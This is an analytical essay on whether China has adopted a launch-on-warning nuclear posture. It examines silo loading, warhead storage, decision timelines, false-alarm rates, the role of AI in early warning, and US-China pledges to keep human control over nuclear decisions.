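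China's Foreign Ministry has publicly disagreed with the academy. At a conference in Shenzhen in October 2019, Fu Cong, then head of the ministry's arms control department, called on all nuclear-armed states to give up launch on warning. No Chinese official had made such a statement before, according to *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack* (Kulacki 2019). When someone at the conference asked about the academy's proposal, Fu replied that he thought launch on warning would be incompatible with no first use.

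Kulacki is concerned about war by mistake, but he doesn't give Fu's reasoning. Fu spoke for the ministry that explains China's nuclear policy to other governments, and the academy advises the armed forces, but neither body commands any missiles. In its account of nuclear policy in the 2025 white paper, the government neither repeats nor withdraws Fu's objection. If China openly adopted the posture, other governments could ask why it had told them to abandon theirs.

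Mount (2024) raises the possibility that Beijing might avoid that embarrassment by keeping the no-first-use pledge but changing what it means. Supporters of the pledge once argued that it and China's small arsenal reinforced each other. Pan Zhenqiang, a retired PLA general, wrote in 2018 that China would have to expand its arsenal greatly before it could abandon the pledge. China has since greatly expanded its arsenal, so the size of the force no longer offers the same reassurance. An early-warning counterstrike would let the government keep the pledge's wording while treating an enemy launch, rather than an explosion, as the first use.

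### Having the means

The evidence is strongest that China has the means to launch before incoming missiles hit, and weakest that it has made this standing policy, meaning that its leaders have ordered the forces to stay ready for such a launch. China could have the means and still plan to wait until after impact. It could also rehearse a launch before impact without making it standing policy.

The most careful public judgement comes from Logan and Saunders, in a study for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. They find that China has the sensors, ready missiles and command system for a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture, but that the PLA "does not appear to have shifted" to one yet.

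The study dates from July 2025, according to *China Nuclear Capabilities Research*, a list from INSS, the research institute of the National Defense University in Washington. The university posted a summary in November, and the Pentagon published its newest report in December. The study's finding that China had not yet shifted is therefore not a rebuttal of that report.

The report's most important claim is that China has loaded more than 100 of its new silos with DF-31-class missiles. Liang's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (2026) puts the figure at "some 100", about a third of the silos in the new fields. These missiles use solid fuel, so they don't need fueling before launch. Because silos are easy targets, loading them is the best evidence that China at least wants the option of launching before an incoming strike lands.

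But silos can protect missiles even without early warning. If an attacker couldn't tell which 100 silos were full, it would have to hit all 320. At two warheads per silo, destroying the 100 missiles would take 640 warheads. China might have built the extra silos partly to make an attacker use that many.

Missiles also need warheads, and a missile in a silo may not have one. Hans Kristensen and colleagues write in the July 2026 Nuclear Notebook, a survey published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that they believe most Chinese warheads are in storage. Cheng cites a 2024 estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that only about 24 were mounted on missiles. Kristensen and Matt Korda, who co-wrote the survey, also produced that estimate, so it isn't independent support.

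Even if all 24 warheads had been on single-warhead missiles in the new silos, at least three-quarters of the 100 or so loaded silos would still have held missiles with no warhead. The estimate is older than the Pentagon's report, and China may have mounted many more since. But a missile that needs hours of work before it can carry a warhead can't take part in an early-warning counterstrike.

American intelligence agencies may have better information. According to Cheng, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed in 2024 that China was bringing its newer silos into an early-warning counterstrike posture, though how many is uncertain. The Pentagon reported the same year that the Rocket Force could keep some units at heightened readiness while others stayed in peacetime status, with their launchers, missiles and warheads kept separate. Such a mix could explain why one analyst finds signs of high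 alert while another finds most warheads in storage.

Submarines could reduce the need for an early launch, because an enemy can't easily find and destroy them. On 6 July 2026 China fired what analysts believe was a JL-2 submarine-launched missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. From waters near China, a JL-2 can reach Alaska and Hawaii but not the continental United States. However, Kristensen and colleagues note that the Pentagon estimates China's submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3. In December 2026, Zhang still found "real limits" in China's submarine force. While those limits last, China has more reason to worry about losing its silos.

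### Practising the launch

In December 2024 the Rocket Force launched several intercontinental missiles in "quick succession", which the Pentagon took as evidence that the force could rapidly fire multiple missiles from silos. Liang notes that the Pentagon first reported these launches in the 2025 edition of its report, and that it had described a similar test from September 2023. Two tests in 15 months suggest that the Rocket Force considers rapid launch worth practising.

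Rapid firing from silos is most useful if the silos are about to be destroyed. But many missiles arriving together are also harder for a defence to stop, and a country planning to strike first would want the same ability. Firing a few missiles quickly also doesn't show that China could empty whole silo fields in time. If leaders gave the order at 12:20 and enemy warheads landed at 12:30, the Rocket Force would have to launch one missile every six seconds on average to fire 100 before they hit.

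The missile that China fired into the Pacific in September 2024 is weaker evidence. Decker Eveleth, an analyst at the research organisation CNA, suggested that the launch might have simulated an early-warning counterstrike and shown Chinese leaders that the PLA was reliable. Cheng treats it as evidence of preparation only if Eveleth is right. The missile was probably a DF-31AG, which is launched from a truck rather than a silo, and the State Council Information Office says China notified relevant countries beforehand. A single launch on a planned date tests the missile and its crew, but not their ability to react to a surprise.

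In a full test of early-warning counterstrike, warning officers would receive a simulated satellite alert, check it against radar data and report to the leadership, and missile crews would then carry out a launch order, all within half an hour. The PLA could rehearse this indoors without firing anything, so it may have done so many times. Public sources describe drills in which Rocket Force units practise high alert, but they don't show whether those drills include the warning centres or the leaders who would decide whether to launch.

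### Adopting it as policy

The Pentagon's 2025 report, as quoted by Liang, says that China is "probably" making progress "on its attempts to achieve" an early-warning counterstrike capability. The report doesn't claim that China has adopted the posture, and its judgement is more cautious than many summaries of it.

Cheng goes further and judges that China is "likely adopting" the posture. The paper, from December 2025, shortly before the Pentagon's new report, cites four indicators: warning satellites, warning radars, silos on higher alert, and Chinese research that favours the idea. All four point towards adoption, but China would also need the satellites and radars for missile defence, and engineers might write such papers before leaders had approved the operation. Only the silos on higher alert bear directly on policy, and Cheng relies on the Defense Intelligence Agency for that evidence.

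Cheng is also uncertain what form the posture would take, including how many silos would be part of it and how much verification leaders would demand. Cheng thinks the shift is under way, while Logan and Saunders conclude that it apparently hasn't happened. They could both be right if the shift has begun but isn't complete.

A year later, Zhang writes only that China has, according to the Pentagon, "begun building a launch-on-warning capability". Zhang doesn't present it as an established posture, and finds that the new force is limited in readiness and at sea. Zhang's caution deserves some weight because this is the most recent of the assessments and draws heavily on Chinese-language sources. Zhang also expects the extent of the buildup to depend heavily on which missile defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds, so American decisions could increase or reduce the pressure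 to launch early.

Chinese officials have denied a shift to launch on warning, but their clearest statements are old. Fu said in 2019 that he was unaware of Putin's remarks about a joint warning project, and that such a project would not mean China was moving to launch on warning. A former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory told Kulacki privately that Russian help would make China more aware of what was happening but would not change its nuclear doctrine or practice. Both men spoke before China began building the three silo fields, so their statements may have been accurate at the time but don't establish what the policy is now.

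China may have adopted launch on warning only for a serious crisis, an option Zhao suggested in 2015. That would fit both the academy's phrase "when necessary" and the old system of alert stages. In peacetime most warheads would stay in storage, so a false alarm could do little harm. As a war approached, crews would mount warheads on the missiles in the silos, and the leadership would prepare to act on a warning.

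Such a policy would explain most of the public evidence, including the loaded silos, the rapid launches and the stored warheads. It would be very hard to confirm from outside, because in peacetime it would look almost the same as having the capability without having decided to use it. The clearest visible sign would be warheads moving from the central store and regional depots to the silo fields.

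## What the posture would demand of automated warning

If China mounted warheads on its silo missiles in a crisis, its leaders would be preparing to act within minutes of receiving a warning. Logan and Saunders find that China has the rudiments of such a posture. It has not published a launch schedule, so any timeline has to combine reported figures, geometry and guesses.

### Thirty minutes, or fifteen

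If the United States fired Minuteman missiles from Montana at the silo field in Gansu, about 9,900 kilometres away, the warheads would land after about 30 minutes, averaging 5.6 kilometres a second over the ground. A submarine firing from 5,000 kilometres away, on a flattened path about 200 kilometres up, could hit the silos in half that time. The table shows how many minutes after the enemy's launch each step would happen.

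| Step | Missile from Montana | Missile from a submarine | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 | Pentagon's reported figure |
| An alert reaches a command centre | 4 | 4 | Pentagon's reported figure, counted from launch |
| Officers finish assessing the satellite data | 6 | 6 | Assumption: 2 minutes |
| Leaders join a secure call | 10 | 10 | Assumption: 4 minutes |
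| A radar beside the silos detects the warheads | 20 | 10 | Radar horizon |
| Leaders hear the radar result | 21 | 11 | Assumption: 1 minute |
| Last moment to decide | 23 | 8 | Counted back from impact |
| Crews have received and checked the order | 26 | 11 | Assumption: 3 minutes |
| Last Chinese missile gets clear, first warhead lands | 30 | 15 | Assumption: 4 minutes |

In the attack from Montana, the leaders have 13 minutes between joining the call and the last moment to decide. For the first 11 minutes they have only satellite data, and the radar data reaches them with two minutes left.

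The assumptions could easily be wrong by more than that. If the order took five minutes to reach the crews instead of three, the last moment to decide would be minute 21, just as the radar report came in. Four minutes for the launch is probably optimistic, since firing 100 missiles in that time means one every 2.4 seconds. The timeline also depends on a north-facing radar beside the silos, where China's known radar coverage is thin.

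The 11 minutes before the radar report are still useful. Officers could look at a second satellite's data, check whether another country had announced a space launch, and make sure nobody had fed a simulated attack into the system. Such checks would catch a mistake like the American one of 1979.

In a false alarm, though, the radar would detect nothing. The leaders could conclude nothing from that before minute 20, because real warheads would still be below the horizon. They would then have three minutes to judge whether the radar had detected nothing because no missiles were coming or because it had failed.

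The submarine attack doesn't fit the schedule, because the deadline to decide comes two minutes before the leaders join the call and before the radar detects anything. China could still launch in time if its leaders were already waiting in a command post. If it took one minute to reach them, they would have one minute left to decide, using only satellite data.

China could also authorise commanders in advance to fire without asking. Niu (2025), a doctoral researcher at Tsinghua University, says in *Nuclear Weapons and China's National Security* that this could lead to accidental nuclear war, since a commander might act on incomplete or inaccurate information. Niu takes the point from the Chinese nuclear scholar Wu Riqiang, who also describes China's command system as highly centralised and built more to prevent mistaken launches than to guarantee intended ones. Such a system would probably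 need more time than the table allows.

### A force that can wait

If China planned to ride out the attack, its officers would get the same alert at minute 4 and its leaders would join the same call, but nobody would have to order a launch by minute 23. Soon after minute 30 they would know whether any warheads had exploded. If none had, the alarm was false, and China's missiles would still be in their silos. Leaders who had launched on the warning would also learn then that it was false, but they could not recall their missiles.

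If China waits and the attack is real, it could lose most of its silo missiles, and the damage might stop leaders from getting an order through to the rest.

Tong Zhao objects to the posture largely because of the pressure it puts on decision-makers. In the 2025 *Foreign Policy* article, Zhao argues that China may be building what it needs for launch under attack, and that the posture would increase the pressure on its leaders and make it easier to misread a threat. At a February 2026 seminar for the Program on Science and Global Security, he argued that it could make technical and operational errors more likely and more harmful.

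The argument about harm is clearly right, as the comparison with a waiting force shows. The argument about likelihood needs another step, because glare causes false satellite warnings just as often whether or not anyone plans to launch on them. But the posture adds opportunities for error. For example, crews would have live warheads on their missiles and might mistake a rehearsal for a real order.

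Zhao also asks how adversaries would respond. If American planners believed that China would launch on warning, they would have a reason to disable its satellites and radars at the start of an attack. Chinese officers would then have to treat an unexplained sensor failure as a possible first move, even if the cause was a software fault.

The retired PLA officer Zhou Bo warned in 2024 that higher readiness makes false alarms more likely. He was criticising President Biden's nuclear posture, but the point applies to any country. Forces at high readiness disperse and rehearse more often, so the other side's sensors and analysts have more activity to misread. Leaders who believe the enemy is ready to strike are also more likely to believe an alarm.

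Other Chinese experts think the danger is receding. According to Niu, they argued at an unofficial US-China meeting in Shanghai in March 2024 that only a country with a very small, insecure arsenal would want to launch on warning, so China's larger force should make it less interested. The American and Soviet record is strong evidence against this. Both countries kept the option of launching on warning when they had thousands of warheads, partly because so many of their missiles were in silos.

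### How rarely the system may be wrong

Besides leaving people little time to catch an error, the posture requires a warning system that makes very few. Suppose leaders will launch only if they are at least 99 per cent sure that an attack is real, and that the system detects nearly every real attack. Then, approximately:

acceptable false alarms per day = chance of a real attack that day × (1 − 0.99) / 0.99

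In other words, real attacks must be 99 times as likely as false alarms that pass every check and reach the leaders. The chances of attack in the table are invented.

| Situation | Chance of a real attack on a given day | False alarms the leaders could accept |
|---|---|---|
| War with the United States | 1 in 100 | One in 27 years |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | One in 270 years |
| Ordinary peacetime | 1 in a million | One in 270,000 years |

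No country could verify the lower two rates from experience. A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* days without a false alarm, one can be 95 per cent confident that the daily rate is below 3/*n*. China has had probable warning satellites for about ten years. Ten years without a false alarm would show, with that confidence, only that false alarms happen less often than about once every three years and four months. Engineers can test the system against simulated attacks and recorded glare, but those tests cover only the causes of false alarms they have thought of.

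The table also shows that leaders' confidence in an alarm depends heavily on what they already believe about the enemy. Suppose the system gives one false alarm in 27 years, and leaders at war put the chance of a nuclear attack at 1 in 100 a day. If they receive an alarm, they can reasonably be 99 per cent sure it is real. But if the true chance is only 1 in 10,000 a day, the alarm is as likely to be false as real. Better sensors would reduce false alarms, but they wouldn't correct the leaders' view of American intentions.

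Zhao's more recent work is therefore relevant to warning, although its subject is much wider. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Zhao (2026) argues that widening gaps in perception increasingly shape the US-China nuclear relationship, more than deliberate strategy does. If he is right, Chinese leaders could badly misjudge the chance of an attack just when an alarm forced them to rely on that judgement.

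Software can build in a similar mistake. In training, a program also picks up an estimate of how common attacks are, often from the mix of examples in its training data. If half of those examples were attacks, it might report a 97 per cent probability of attack for some pattern of sensor readings, which would be correct for that mix. If only one in 1,000 of the events it reviewed in service were attacks, the same readings would mean a probability of about 3 per cent. Engineers can correct for this only with a realistic figure for how common attacks are, and no such figure exists.

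### Does AI buy time?

Some Chinese analysts are more hopeful. Richter and Tom cite Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, who wrote in the Chinese journal *Foreign Affairs Review* in 2022 that AI could improve the quality of early-warning data, help separate real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time to decide. The hope for better data is reasonable, since the classifier that Li Wenjie's team proposed for infrared satellites would help provide it.

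Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Science wrote that the United States could use AI to cut its nuclear decision-making from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". Chris Buckley of *The New York Times* quoted them in a November 2026 review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies. Stanciuc (2026) summarises the review in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. The researchers' figure refers to American decisions and is unrelated to the 90 seconds within which Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a launch.

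The figure is a forecast of what the United States might do, and it is unclear from the quoted sentence which steps would become shorter. The forecast also fits a wider fear among Chinese researchers, who, according to Stanciuc, warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. If Chinese leaders thought that mobile launchers could no longer hide, they would have more reason to fire early. If they thought Washington could decide in 90 seconds, they might want to decide as quickly.

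The timeline gives a rough limit on how much time faster processing could save China. Software could shorten the processing of satellite data, the officers' assessment and the radar report, which together take five and a half minutes. If all three became instant, leaders facing the attack from Montana would join the call at minute 5.5 and have 17.5 minutes before the deadline instead of 13. The actual gain would be smaller, because a faster computer can't shorten the time a satellite needs to watch the plume.

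Faster software would give the leaders three minutes after the radar result instead of two. A radar 2,000 kilometres further north would give them eight minutes even with the slower software, because it would detect the warheads six minutes earlier. Moving the radar would therefore help far more with confirming an attack than speeding up the computer.

In the submarine attack, the same speed becomes dangerous. With instant processing, the leaders would join the call two and a half minutes before the deadline, but the radar would still not detect the warheads until two minutes after the deadline. Faster software would therefore give the leaders time to order a launch when they otherwise would have had none, but they would have to order it without radar confirmation.

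Where AI does save minutes, leaders could use them to have a separate team examine the original data or to wait for the radar. They could also launch earlier, which would get more missiles out of their silos. Only the first two uses make a mistaken launch less likely, so Zhang and Du's argument depends on China having a rule or habit of using the time to check. The evidence that it has one is mixed. Chinese military writers stress quick reaction, but Wu describes a command system designed mainly to prevent mistakes.

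The Chinese government has sounded more worried than Zhang and Du. In a 2021 position paper, it listed "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" among the risks of military AI (quoted in Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, gave a similar warning at a UN meeting in Geneva.

Having a person in charge doesn't guarantee that errors are caught either. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, recounts a CNN story about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a large language model to write an intelligence report in spring 2026. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept it. People supervised the work and still began to act on a false result,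 probably with more time to question it than a warning centre would have. However, a program that writes reports is very different from one that classifies radar echoes, and Biddle's suggestion that the incident could have led to human extinction is a stretch.

### What Xi and Biden agreed

On 16 November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments didn't define "control", so it is unclear whether the statement covers only the decision to launch or also the software used to warn leaders of an attack.

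| What the software does | Who decides to launch | Does the wording rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes glare from satellite images | Leaders | No |
| Combines all sensor data into one probability of attack | Leaders, using a figure they have little time to check | No |
| Recommends a launch and shows a countdown | Leaders, under pressure from the recommendation | No |
| Launches when the probability passes a threshold | No person | Yes |

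One could read the statement more broadly and argue that leaders don't control a decision if they can't examine the evidence for it. A warning system that showed them only a fused verdict, without separate sensor results, might then breach the statement. Neither government has publicly adopted that reading, and it would be hard to enforce because outsiders can't inspect Chinese or American warning displays.

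Richter and Tom take the statement as a sign that both leaders recognise the need to guard against unauthorised use. But a launch ordered through the proper channels on a false alarm would be authorised. Richter and Tom also judge that China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system, so the statement's wording rules out only something China probably doesn't want.

In *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches nuclear weapons on its own, though they have not formally committed to renouncing one. It argues that the military effects of AI depend more on the organisations that use it than on what any one model can do. For a warning centre, that would mean asking who may question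 the software's result and how long they have to do so.

Niu wondered in 2025 whether the agreement would survive Donald Trump's second term. China's account of the Trump-Xi summit in September 2026 includes the line "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan considers this an echo of the 2024 statement. The new line covers all AI, but it is even less specific about what people must control. Lora Saalman, who conducted the 2018 survey of Chinese writing on military AI, wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems despite their agreement on human control.

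### Red lines and hotlines

Two members of a long-running US-China dialogue published proposals for managing military AI shortly before that summit. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes the proposals, by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson would let only people start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications.

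Those proposals don't directly regulate warning software, but a ban on autonomous cyberattacks could make false alarms less likely if it covered warning satellites and radars. A cyberattack might insert false missile tracks into the data or switch off a radar when it is most needed. The ban would be hard to verify because a government under attack would struggle to tell whether an intruding program was acting on orders, and a state that had broken the agreement could blame a malfunction.

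Jiang also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words for very different amounts of automation. The definition could bring warning software under the 2024 agreement. A useful one might, for example, require that leaders receive satellite and radar results separately. Beijing and Washington would be hard to persuade, because each would have to discuss how its own warning centres work. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

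Jiang also suggests a military hotline for AI incidents, over which one side could explain that an operation was accidental or still under investigation. The existing lines give little reason to think this would work. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University recalls that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023, and thinks Beijing may need days to decide how to respond. According to Niu, every existing US-China channel requires more than 24 hours' notice to arrange a call, while a missile from Montana would arrive in about 30 minutes.

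Even a hotline that connected instantly would have limited value once an alarm had started. If Chinese leaders called at minute 10 to ask whether the United States had launched, an American president would say no either way. A hotline could do more in slower cases, such as when the United States needed to warn China that a test rocket had gone off course or explain why a Chinese satellite had suddenly stopped working.

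Some Chinese experts also object to the whole approach and would rather discuss preventing crises. They compare the American interest in crisis management to asking China to fit a seat belt so that the United States can drive more recklessly. Niu thinks notice of missile launches could satisfy both sides, because it prevents misunderstandings. China first gave the United States and several other countries such notice before its September 2024 test. But a notice has to reach the radar crew. Norway told Russia about its research rocket before the 1995 launch, but the message never reached the crew on duty.

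### The official channel

At the September 2026 summit, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the two days of talks ended without a formal AI agreement. Lonergan points out that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and prefers to judge them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other.

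The US-China talks on AI are poorly suited to nuclear warning because of who runs them. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place within the two countries' trade consultations, and China's Commerce Ministry announced it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side. In a 10 November speech quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the two sides expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Trade officials are unlikely to know how a PLA warning centre confirms an alert, so the work on military crisis communications may matter more for false alarms than the AI channel does.

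Perry World House is more optimistic about agreements in this area. It argues that armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement wouldn't go out of date as quickly as the pace of AI development suggests. It also argues that commercial testing standards are partly public, so they are easier to cite. The first argument probably holds for missile warning, where equipment stays in service for decades, but the second is weaker there because armed forces keep the data and the tests secret.

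### What China could do alone

China could reduce the risk without waiting for an agreement. Niu suggests that it state publicly, perhaps in a regular white paper on its nuclear forces, that the new silos don't mean a shift to launch on warning. Such a statement would be easy to make and might calm American planners, though they couldn't verify it. It would also remove some of the ambiguity that the academy's strategists recommended in 2013.

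A change to the warning display would be easier to trust, at least for Chinese leaders. Engineers could keep the fused result but show the satellite and radar assessments beside it, using separate software for each to limit shared errors. Comparing the assessments might use up half of the two minutes after the radar report, but officers could shorten the comparison by rehearsing it often and deciding beforehand who has the authority to declare a mismatch.

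Leaders could also limit what an unconfirmed satellite alert allows them to do. At minute 10 they might order mobile launchers to scatter and crews to prepare, since both steps are reversible, but wait for radar to confirm the attack before ordering a launch. In the submarine case, this would mean waiting for the explosions and relying on the launchers and submarines that survived. Even the reversible steps carry a risk. Niu describes how the United States might misread a rise in Chinese alert levels during a crisis as preparation for an attack, and strike first to limit the damage to itself.
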